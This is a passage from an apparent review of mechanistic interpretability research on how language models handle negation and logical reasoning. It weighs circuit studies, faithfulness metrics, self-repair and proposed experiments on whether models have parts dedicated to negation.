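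The objection is that models may combine almost every feature with every other. A sentence like these is true when either the city and country match or the sentence is negated, but not both. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR. In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks argued that linear probes seem able to read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features from language models, even when the model has no apparent use for it. If this is generally true, a probe could detect whether negated sentences are true even in a model with no mechanism for truth.

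Producing an XOR takes very little. Let *a* be 1 if the city and country belong together and 0 otherwise, and let *n* be 1 if the sentence is negated and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes max(0, *a* + *n* − 1) is active only when both are 1, and

*a* + *n* − 2 × max(0, *a* + *n* − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which is when the sentence is true. One suitable neuron is enough, and an MLP layer has thousands. Some of them may respond to such combinations without training having favoured them for that purpose.

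Bao and colleagues tested whether their probes could find a truth direction in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This rules out the probes having created the direction themselves. It doesn't answer the XOR objection, because a model with random weights hasn't learned which animals are fish and so has no association to combine with anything.

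The size of the signal is better evidence against a by-product, because an accidental combination of features would probably be faint compared with the features themselves. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *G* is faint, accounting for about a quarter as much variation as *P*. In the middle layers, however, *G* is larger than *P*, and a probe trained only on affirmative sentences classifies negated ones correctly. The probe had no labelled negated sentences from which to learn the combination, so truth must have been more prominent than association in the vectors themselves.

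Truth is also prominent in those vectors. Poulis and colleagues found that a single truth direction at layer 25 accounted for 13.6% of the variation among negated sentences about cities. The model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so an average direction would account for about 0.02%. Sentences from one template vary little in other ways, which inflates the figure, but a faint side effect would be very unlikely to produce one this large.

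A model that strengthens this combination over several layers probably uses it, though not necessarily to judge truth. Information about whether a sentence agrees with the facts could also help the model predict whether the text continues with a correction or an explanation. A strong signal also doesn't identify the heads and MLPs that produce it, and these components might combine many other pairs of features.

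A further control would help settle how special truth is. Instead of adding or omitting "not", researchers could vary a word without changing the sentence's truth, as in "Paris is still in France" and "Paris is now in France", and look for the XOR of association and word choice. If this XOR became as prominent in the middle layers as truth does, the truth direction would be weak evidence of a mechanism for truth. If it stayed faint while truth became prominent, training must have affected truth differently from an arbitrary XOR, and researchers could then ablate individual heads and MLPs to find which ones make truth more prominent.

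## Do the findings carry over to other logical tasks and larger models?

Researchers have found truth directions in several model families, but most of the circuits described so far come from GPT-2 small and a few short templates. Researchers have since tested those circuits on other words and models, and looked for similar ones in harder logical tasks. Those tasks involve negation less often than one might expect.

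### The same GPT-2 circuits with other words

Saraipour and Zhang kept the circuits they found with "true" and "false" and changed only the words. The opposite circuit's poor result for "positive" and "negative" is easier to understand next to the results for simple prompts. The table gives average logit differences, with the circuit's share of the full model's figure in brackets.

| Word pair | Simple, full model | Simple, circuit | Opposite, full model | Opposite, circuit |
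|---|---|---|---|---|
| true/false | 1.84 | 1.92 (105%) | 1.26 | 1.31 (104%) |
| right/wrong | 2.03 | 2.16 (106%) | 1.35 | 1.25 (93%) |
| good/bad | 1.77 | 1.99 (112%) | 2.12 | 1.71 (81%) |
| correct/incorrect | 2.12 | 1.68 (79%) | 0.80 | 0.81 (102%) |
| positive/negative | 0.70 | 1.16 (166%) | 3.00 | 1.01 (34%) |

Simple prompts reward a model for repeating the word in the prompt, and opposite prompts reward it for switching to the other one. Suppose that the stated relation between the statements contributes an amount *e* to the right answer in both cases, and that the model also has a fixed preference *r* for repeating. Then

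simple = *e* + *r*, opposite = *e* − *r*,

so *e* is half the sum of the two scores and *r* is half their difference. For the full model, *e* stays between 1.46 and 1.95 across all five pairs, while *r* ranges from +0.66 for "correct" and "incorrect" to −1.15 for "positive" and "negative". The relation therefore matters about equally for every pair. The pairs differ mainly in how willing GPT-2 small is to repeat a word, whatever the relation.

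This would explain both odd results in the last row. With "positive" and "negative", something in the model pushes strongly towards switching. The simple circuit contains only heads that copy, so it lacks that push and scores higher than the model. The opposite circuit contains the suppressing heads found with "true" and "false" but also lacks most of the push, so it scores much lower. The push could come from a head that supplies opposites directly, of the kind Elhelo and Geva looked for, but no one has tested this. One limitation of the calculation is that *e* includes any effect of the two templates stating the relation at different points.

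The numbers support the conclusion that heads that copy or suppress a word do so for many words, but not Saraipour and Zhang's stronger conclusion that the circuits reflect a transferable reasoning mechanism.

### Four somewhat larger models

Saraipour and Zhang also gave the original prompts to four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The last two columns show the same calculation for these models.

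| Model | Simple | Opposite | Effect of relation (*e*) | Preference for repeating (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.86 | 1.21 | 1.53 | +0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 2.61 | 1.36 | −1.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.01 | 2.11 | 1.56 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.03 | −0.50 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

GPT-2 XL seems to be much better than GPT-2 small at opposites and much worse at simple prompts, where it makes the right word only about 12% more likely than the wrong one. But the relation in the prompt has a slightly smaller effect in GPT-2 XL. Nearly half of GPT-2 XL's score on opposite prompts (1.25 of 2.61) could come from a general tendency to call the next statement false after "Statement A is true". A circuit that explained this score would therefore explain both that tendency and any response to the word "opposites".

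LLaMA-3.2-1B on average favours the wrong word on both kinds of prompt, so it has no correct behaviour for a circuit to explain. Saraipour and Zhang still count it among the models in which MLPs matter for opposite prompts. But an MLP can have a large effect on a wrong answer, so a large effect in this model is not evidence of a mechanism for negation.

Among the other three models, only Pythia 1.4B relies on its suppressing heads for opposite prompts, and it is the only one in which the MLPs matter little. Qwen3-1.7B has few suppressing heads. The heads with the most influence on the output generally behave like induction heads. Saraipour and Zhang suggest that negation depends more on MLPs than on attention alone, and describe these results as exploratory. Even so, the results show that head 10.7's counterpart in a newer model might do little on this task.

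### Categorical syllogisms: suppress the repeated term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied syllogisms in Aristotle's sense:

> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The correct answer is "C", and the plausible wrong answer is "B", the middle term that links the two premises. Kim and colleagues count a model as correct if it scores "C" above "B".

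They tested all four sizes of GPT-2 and found that average performance rose by about 140% with letters and 119% with words from the small version to the medium one. If these figures refer to accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, GPT-2 small scored at most about 42% with letters (100/2.4), which is worse than guessing between two answers. GPT-2 small, the model in which Saraipour and Zhang found their "syllogism" circuits, therefore seems unable to complete an ordinary syllogism.

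Kim and colleagues traced the computation in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters:

1. The early layers favour "B", because the first premise already contains "all A are B" and the model tends to repeat it.
2. Induction heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 register at the second "B" that the letter has occurred before.
3. At the position of "C", head 11.10 attends to the second "B" and writes a signal that lowers the score of "B".
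4. Later heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where the preference shifts from "B" to "C".

To find these parts, they replaced the second "B" with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restored internal states from the original prompt. They also computed what head 11.10 writes for each of the 26 letters. It strongly lowered whichever letter it attended to, just as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. (Head 11.10 of GPT-2 small is also a negative head, but the shared number is a coincidence, since the models were trained separately.)

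Head 19.1 was the other head that stood out in the patching experiment. Merullo and colleagues had found that the same head in the same model lowers the score of the wrong name, so at least one head seems to be used for both names and syllogisms. This favours the view that models reuse general-purpose parts.

It is less clear that the circuit performs logic. "C" is the only letter that occurs just once in the prompt, so discarding repeated letters gives the right answer, as it does in the task with Mary and John. Replacing the second "B" removes the link and the repetition together, and so can't distinguish them. Changing a single word would:

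> All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are

"C" no longer follows, because the Bs that are C may not include any A. "B" is the valid answer, since the first premise states it. A circuit that only suppresses a repeated middle term would still favour "C".

General knowledge also interferes with syllogistic reasoning. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", the valid answer is "blond", but "people" makes the conclusion true in the real world. Kim and colleagues report that the circuit remains necessary when words replace letters, but that additional heads, which encode general knowledge, contaminate the result. The larger versions of GPT-2 showed a similar suppression pattern, but individual heads contributed in more complex ways, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign of further contamination.

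They then tested the circuit on other forms of syllogism and found it necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model was right at least 60% of the time. That threshold is low, since guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the claim does not cover forms below it.

Success on a form with "no" or "some are not" would say little about negation in any case, provided that the last term is still what the model has to supply. Consider two valid examples:

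> All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are

> All C are B. Some A are not B. Therefore, some A are not

In both examples, the answer is again "C", the letter that occurs once, and the prompt already contains the "no" or "not" of the conclusion. The model can therefore be right even if it ignores the negation in the premises. If the prompt stopped after "Therefore," and the researcher compared "all" with "no" as the next word, the model would have to use the "no" in the premises to get the first example right.

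### Finding the relevant rule and fact

Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave three models problems like this one. The rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. A and D are true, and B is false. The model has to work out whether C is true.

Hong and colleagues gave models four or six worked examples, after which the models answered with short proofs such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." They studied the models just before they wrote the first letter of the proof. To choose "A", a model must already have found the rule about C and the fact that satisfies it. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B was right about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B was right 86% of the time on a harder version that also included "and".

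All three models contained similar groups of attention heads, which form a sequence:

1. Rule-locating heads look from the letter in the question to the rule that ends in that letter.
2. Mover heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the facts, with more weight on the relevant one.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter that will begin the proof.

In Gemma-2-9B, head 19.11 gives over 85% of its attention within the problem to the last letter of the correct rule, and decision head 30.9 gives about 80% to the correct answer. The MLPs after the first layer had little effect, but Saraipour and Zhang found that MLPs mattered when a model had to produce the opposite truth value.

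To test whether these heads suffice, Hong and colleagues froze all but 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B at the outputs they have when the question asks about E instead of C. The 13 heads restored 94% of the normal logit difference, and the corresponding circuit in Mistral-7B restored 98%. Without the decision heads, the figure for Gemma dropped to −111%, meaning the model answered the other question just as firmly.

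But the two prompts contain identical facts, so the frozen heads still carry correct information about which statements are true. The test therefore shows only that 13 heads can redirect the model from one question to another, not which parts handle truth values.

A second experiment addresses that by swapping the truth values of A and B, so the proof must begin with the other letter. In Mistral-7B, one group of four heads in layer 16, which includes two of the fact-processing heads, depended on the changed facts far more than any other group. Patching what those heads match against in the facts moved the preference about a third of the way to the new answer. These heads respond to truth values, but when the rule uses "or" and only one of its two statements is true, the right letter is the one followed by "true", so a head can find it by looking for that word without evaluating anything.

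The problems include "is false" but never "not", and no step reverses a truth value. When the relevant premise is false, the expected answer is "undetermined" rather than "false", because a rule only specifies what follows when its condition is true.

Gemma-2-27B comes closer to evaluation. Some of its heads attend to "and" and "or" in the rules, and patching them with states from a prompt that has the other word strongly affects the answer. If A is true and B is false, the proof begins with A under "or" and with B under "and", so these heads help determine which fact the proof begins with. Hong and colleagues find no such heads with strong effects in Gemma-2-9B, but they studied that model only on problems with "or", so the difference may not be due to size. The obvious next step is to look for heads in the 27B model that respond to "not" in the same way.

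### Prompts that do contain a negation sign

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts in which negation matters and the answer is a truth value:

> A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is

The sign ¬ means "not". Since B is false, ¬B is true, and so is the whole expression. The prompts cover 11 rules of logic in problems of one or two steps. Four of the rules involve ¬: double negation (two signs cancel out), De Morgan's law ("not both A and B" is equivalent to "¬A or ¬B"), the law of contradiction ("A and ¬A" is always false), and the law of excluded middle ("A or ¬A" is always true).

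When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved 100% of the De Morgan problems and 87% of the double negation problems, but only 54% of the contradiction problems. The model can evidently handle the negation sign in some expressions. The figures aren't broken down by problem length, so the low score on contradiction could come from the second step of the longer problems.

Chen and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using only pairs of prompts where the model answered both versions correctly. They erased information about one part of the prompt at a time by replacing internal outputs with averages. Erasing the facts did the most damage in early layers, erasing the expression in middle layers, and erasing the question in late layers. This order was the same in all four models and did not change when the expression came before the facts.

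They then sorted attention heads by what they attend to. Splitting heads attend to the commas that separate parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". Ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3-14B lowered the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, where the maximum difference is 1. Ablating 64 transmission heads lowered it by 0.72, and ablating random heads outside the three groups did not lower it.

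The groups were less distinct in the other families. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating as few as eight heads from any group reduced accuracy about as much as ablating 64. Mistral-7B performed much worse even when the researchers ablated random heads. In Qwen3-8B, the groups contain 370 of the model's 1,152 heads, nearly a third, so calling them "specialised" is a much weaker claim than it would be for a circuit of five heads.

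None of the three roles amounts to computing "not". The prompts make a negation step hard to detect, because in 99% of the pairs only a fact changes. In the example above, B changes from False to True, which turns the answer from True to False. A head that copies B's value and any part that turns B into ¬B will both respond to that change. The results are also mostly averages over all 11 rules, seven of which contain no negation.

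Moving the sign while leaving the facts alone would isolate negation better:

> A is True, B is False, (A or ¬B) is

> A is True, B is False, (¬A or B) is

The first expression is true and the second is false, although they contain the same symbols. Parts of the model that only retrieve the values of A and B should behave much the same in both cases, while parts that apply ¬ should behave differently.

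The MLPs might perform the missing step. Chen and colleagues measured when MLPs matter but not what they compute, and they list executing Boolean operations as one of several possibilities. Their study shows that a staged organisation recurs in problems with negation, but it does not identify a component that negates.

### Transformers trained only on logic

A transformer could still have a truth-evaluating component, even though these studies didn't find one. Hong and colleagues trained small transformers only on the problems from their study. Models with three layers solved almost all of them, but differently from the pretrained models. A simple probe could read a partial answer from the second layer, and the models' components were harder to separate into roles. Gemma and Mistral, by contrast, do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question.

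Researchers who trained a small transformer only on satisfiability problems found a more explicit procedure. Such a problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to the letters makes a formula true, and the transformer enumerates the possible assignments. Take the formula (A or B) and (¬A or B). It has four assignments to check:

| A | B | A or B | ¬A or B | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
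| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

The formula is satisfiable because it is true in two of the rows. This procedure requires negation, since ¬A must be false in the first two rows and true in the last two.

So the transformer architecture can learn to evaluate a truth table, but a general language model may not. Training only on satisfiability problems pushes a model to use its capacity for checking assignments, whereas predicting ordinary text seldom requires this. A formula with *n* letters also has 2ⁿ assignments, so checking them all in a single pass through the network quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

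### Does writing out the steps move the work elsewhere?

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This could make the search for a negation circuit less important, because the text can store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to compute and hold internally.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the attention heads that carry out written reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. Their synthetic problems list facts such as "K is true" and rules such as "If K then R". At each step, a model selects one or two facts and a rule, then writes the new fact and an updated list of established facts. The examples they give contain neither "not" nor "false", so a model can solve them by following rules from one true statement to the next.

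The models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add a second one, and choosing a rule. For each choice, the researchers used activation patching to find the heads that read the relevant information and those that make the selection. In Llama, a single head had an effect of more than 30% on the choice of rule. Ablating the heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, reduced the share of correct steps to almost zero in every model. Ablating the same number of random heads reduced it far less.

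Writing out the steps therefore doesn't remove the need for internal circuits. Without these heads, the models still followed the format, but the steps were wrong. Phi-4 did no better than guessing, scoring 44.6% on ProntoQA, a logic benchmark with two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. The heads also contribute to tasks other than logic. Ablating all of them lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, considerably more than ablating random heads did, although ablating any one of the three groups did not.

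How much of the reasoning a model does as it writes, rather than beforehand, also depends on what it writes first. In the problems of Hong and colleagues, the proof starts with the decisive letter, so the model has to find both the rule and the fact before it writes anything. If the examples in the prompt had started by copying out the relevant rule, the model could have found the rule first and the fact afterwards.

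Written steps can break a nested negation into single reversals. If A is true, a model can write that ¬A is false, and then that ¬¬A is true. This would fit Gu and Chen's finding that more reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's answers to nested negations. The model then doesn't need to chain reversals internally, but it must still turn one truth value into the other at each step, and which of its parts do this remains an open question.

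A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answer, which is partly why Chen and colleagues excluded such reasoning from their study. The experiments by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue don't show whether models use what they have written, because when the researchers changed a fact, they changed it both in the problem and in the model's running list. Researchers could test this by altering only the written line "¬A is false" and checking whether the next line changes.

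Across these studies, the tasks with the most detailed circuits contain the least negation:

| Study | Task | Negation in the prompts | Models | Main components found | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saraipour and Zhang | Give the opposite of a stated truth value | "Opposites", but no "not" | GPT-2 small, with brief tests of four larger models | Suppressing heads and MLPs | Four other word pairs and the larger models |
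| Kim and colleagues | Complete a categorical syllogism | None in the main form | Four sizes of GPT-2 | Induction heads, a suppressing head and mover heads | Words for letters, other forms and other sizes |
| Hong and colleagues | Begin a proof from rules and facts | "False", but no "not" | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B | Heads that find rules and facts, and heads for "and" and "or" in the 27B model | Comparison of similar circuits in the three models |
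| Chen and colleagues | Evaluate a logical expression | ¬ in 4 of 11 rules | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Heads that mark boundaries, move information and retrieve facts | Two prompt orders, one or two steps, and all four models |
| Nguyen, Dang and Inoue | Write a proof step by step | None in the synthetic examples | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 | Heads that select facts and rules | Two logic benchmarks and a test of general knowledge |

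## What circuit experiments can and cannot show about specialisation

The evidence for several of the circuits described so far depends on a faithfulness score. Even a high score does not show whether a circuit is dedicated to its task, and the score can change a lot depending on how researchers run the test.

### The score depends on the method of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the names circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues changed the details:

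- Ablating individual connections between components instead of whole heads gave a substantially higher score.
- Using outputs from another prompt instead of averages gave a lower one.
- Ablating at every position in the text, and not only at the positions outside the circuit, also lowered the score.

Some combinations scored above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, which used specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

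The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2 (invented figures). Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%, whereas dividing first gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. The first score is 100% even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores for the names circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

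A defender of circuit analysis can reply that the scores differ because the ablations measure different things, and Miller and colleagues largely agree. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, including any signal that the sentence needs a name. Replacing the head's output with its average over sentences that all need a name preserves that signal, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues showed a similar effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a program had compiled it into the weights. One connection carried only information about word positions, which are the same in every prompt, so the correct circuit included it under zero ablation but not under replacement from another prompt. They therefore recommend reporting the exact procedure with the score, and testing a circuit made of connections by ablating connections.

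The choice of averages could decide the result of a negation experiment. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit for opposites using averages only from prompts that contain the word "opposites". The averaged heads outside the circuit still carry that word's contribution, so the circuit could score well even if the part that responds to "opposites" lies outside it. Averaging over a balanced mixture of "matches" and "opposites" prompts would remove most of this advantage.

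### Different circuits can explain the same answers

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the operation behind the by-product objection to truth probes. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

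They also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose states they could swap with exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements in total. Doan and colleagues tested their polarity formula with a learned version of this search, so even perfect success rates would not have ruled out a rival formula.

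The figure of 85 circuits probably overstates the problem for specialisation, because two circuits count as different if they differ in even one connection, whether or not it affects the output. If all 85 shared two indispensable neurons, those neurons could still be a dedicated mechanism, but if some of the circuits had no neurons in common, none of them could be the only mechanism.

The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number, so the ambiguity may be less severe in language models, which learn a great many tasks. However, the researchers warn that toy networks differ drastically from language models.

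More than one circuit may account for the same behaviour. A pragmatic reply is that an explanation needs to predict and control behaviour but needn't be the only one that does. That is reasonable for someone who wants to change how a model handles "not". It doesn't support the claim that particular heads are dedicated to negation, because that claim is about which parts of the model handle it, and another circuit might do so equally well.

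In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in real language models. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to repeat a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data. For each model, they ran an automated circuit search three times per band and three times on a mixture, which produced 75 circuits in total.

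In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Repeating the search with new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words. The small gap was statistically reliable in all five models, so a researcher who compared only the lists of connections could have concluded that models process rare and common words differently.

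Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections common to all conditions and adding those found for only one. In the largest model, the added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 97% as much as on the condition where they were found. They call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but do the same job.

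To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. The tests detected the difference in six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. However, the tests compared connections between whole components, so they could still miss specialised features inside a head or MLP.

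The two studies of GPT-2 small that found entirely different heads for negation may therefore not have found different mechanisms. A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections it includes. It rose by up to 85 percentage points when circuits kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections that the search selected. Saraipour and Zhang's circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, so connections outside the proposed mechanism may have raised their scores too.

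### Other parts can take over after an ablation

An ablation can also make an important part look dispensable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model completes facts such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct measure is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The ablation measure is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

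Ablation should do at least as much damage as the direct measure suggests, because it also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, it did less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. With invented numbers, a layer might contribute 2.0 to the right answer's logit. If a later attention layer then adds an extra 0.9 and the MLPs subtract 0.7 less, the total falls by only

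2.0 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.4.

An ablation study would measure an effect of 0.4, which might make the layer seem minor. But the compensation is usually partial, since McGrath and colleagues note that ablation still reduced the score on average. A large measured effect is therefore real, and self-repair is mostly a reason to doubt small ones.

Copy suppression in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small could produce this kind of compensation on the prompts about truth values. If a researcher ablates a head that copies "true", head 10.7 should suppress the word less, and the copying head will look less important than it is.

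Saraipour and Zhang mention the Hydra effect to explain why their circuit for complex prompts still works after either of two groups of heads is ablated. Since the groups don't influence each other, a simpler explanation is that each is sufficient by itself. Measuring the remaining group's output before and after the ablation would show whether it changes to compensate or stays the same.

Researchers who use ablation can address self-repair by reporting both measures and ablating suspected backups together. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of heads, so they need some evidence about which heads act as backups before they start.

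### One template, one task

Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. In Miller and colleagues' tests, even the names circuit scored higher when the prompt gave the two names in one order than in the other.

The evidence on larger changes is mixed. Researchers who added further mentions of the correct name to the names task found circuits with the same components as the original. These circuits shared 92% of the original's connections with one extra mention and 85% with two. This favours the defenders, because the same components still complete the task even though the original procedure of discarding the repeated name no longer works on such prompts. It also shows that identifying a circuit's components is not enough to establish which algorithm they carry out.

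*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of the same task could share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant could reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. It proposes grouping examples that the model appears to process similarly, then finding one circuit per group. The paper treats these groups as hypotheses and tests whether their circuits behave differently.

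That result doesn't necessarily conflict with phantom specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, whereas variants of a task can change what the model has to do. Running each circuit on the other set of prompts is the informative test in both cases. If the circuit still works, the differences between the circuits probably don't matter. If it fails, the model may be using a different mechanism.

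Circuits can also differ between inputs because the model processes those inputs differently, rather than because the method is flawed. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent reasoning process across inputs, and finds that it helps predict how well a model generalises. If a model uses different circuits for "not", "never" and "by no means", it may have no general procedure for negation.

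The appendix of Saraipour and Zhang's paper lists a second wording for opposites, "Statement B has the opposite truth value of A", but gives no separate scores for it. An easy first test for GPT-2 small would be to find the circuit with one wording and test it on the other, which would show whether the circuit depends on the template.

### Selectivity is the missing measurement

A circuit that passes every check so far could still consist of parts that the model needs for everything. Passing these checks means that the circuit has a high score under several ablations, no circuit without its main heads does as well, removing it together with its backups breaks negation, and it works with several negative words.

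The MLP in the first layer of GPT-2 small works as an extension of the step that turns words into vectors, so most later parts of the model depend on it. Ablating it would probably ruin the model's answers about opposites, along with most of its other answers. A study that measured only the damage to negation could not distinguish this MLP from a negation mechanism.

Most studies of negation do not include the measurement needed to make this distinction. Of the five tests of dedication, researchers have given the least attention to whether an intervention spares other abilities, perhaps because those who want to explain negation have little reason to collect data on anything else.

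Adding a few affirmative prompts wouldn't be enough to show that a component is specific to negation. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit on negated prompts and by 5 on affirmative ones, and an ablation lowers both leads by 2. The model now gets the negated prompts wrong and the affirmative ones right, so the ablated component looks specific to negation even though it contributes equally to both. This could happen in practice, because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did far better on affirmative prompts than on negated ones.

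### A double dissociation for negation

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to account for differences in difficulty between tasks. If damage to one brain area impairs reading but not arithmetic, reading may just be the more fragile skill. If damage to another area impairs arithmetic but not reading, a difference in fragility can't explain both findings, which together form a double dissociation.

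For negation in a language model, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Take prompts with "not" that the model answers correctly, and choose the components that matter most on half of them. Call these the negation set.
2. Fix that set, then ablate it on unseen prompts with other wordings, such as "never", "by no means" and "fails to".
3. Ablate it on affirmative prompts where the right answer has about the same lead as on the negated ones.
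4. Ablate it on tasks that require suppression without negation, such as avoiding the repeated name in the sentences about Mary and John.
5. Choose a second set of components on half of those suppression tasks. Ablate this suppression set on the remaining suppression tasks and on the unseen negation prompts.
6. Repeat the ablations with random components, and with components from the same layers whose outputs are about as large.

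Random components alone are too weak a baseline. A random choice will include many heads that are nearly idle on these prompts, so almost any set of active heads would look important beside it. A simple measure of the specific damage on a task is

specific damage = loss with the chosen set − loss with equally active components.

For a dedicated mechanism, this should be large on the new negation wordings and close to zero in steps 3 and 4.

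The numbers in the following table are invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points. Each of the last three columns shows a pattern that one of the three views might predict.

| Components ablated | Tested on | A few specialised parts | Reused suppression | Stages across the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation set | New negation wordings | 40 | 35 | 12 |
| Negation set | Matched affirmative prompts | 4 | −3 | 10 |
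| Negation set | Suppression without negation | 4 | 33 | 8 |
| Suppression set | New negation wordings | 4 | 32 | 6 |
| Suppression set | Suppression without negation | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Equally active components | New negation wordings | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Random components | New negation wordings | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the column for specialised parts contains a double dissociation. Removing the negation set lowers the negation score by 40 points and the suppression score by 4, and removing the suppression set has the reverse effect.

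If negation reuses general suppression, the two sets of heads will be largely the same and performance on both tasks will fall. The loss of −3 on affirmative prompts means that performance improved, as it did on simple prompts when Saraipour and Zhang ablated head 10.7. A researcher who used only affirmative prompts for comparison would see performance collapse on negation and improve on the affirmative prompts, and would wrongly conclude that the heads are dedicated to negation.

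In the last column, ablating the negation set does only 3 points more damage to negation than ablating equally active components (12 − 9), and it damages affirmative prompts nearly as much as negated ones. This weak result could mean that the computation is spread out, but it could also occur if the researcher chose the wrong components or if the ablations set off self-repair. Enlarging the set step by step would help to separate these cases. If the computation is spread out, accuracy on negated and affirmative prompts should decline together as the set grows. If a few specialised parts were missing from the set or had backups, accuracy on negation should drop sharply once the set includes them all, while affirmative accuracy stays high.

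Self-repair can also create a false dissociation. A head might serve both negated and affirmative prompts but have a backup only for the affirmative ones, so ablating it would impair performance only on the negated ones. Measuring the head's direct contribution before ablation would reveal this, because the contribution would be similar on both kinds of prompt.

The result could depend on the size of the units tested, as in Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with neurons or features before ruling out a dedicated mechanism. They would also need a positive control like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues built. Testing a small transformer trained so that one known group of components reverses answers would show whether the experiment can detect a negation mechanism.
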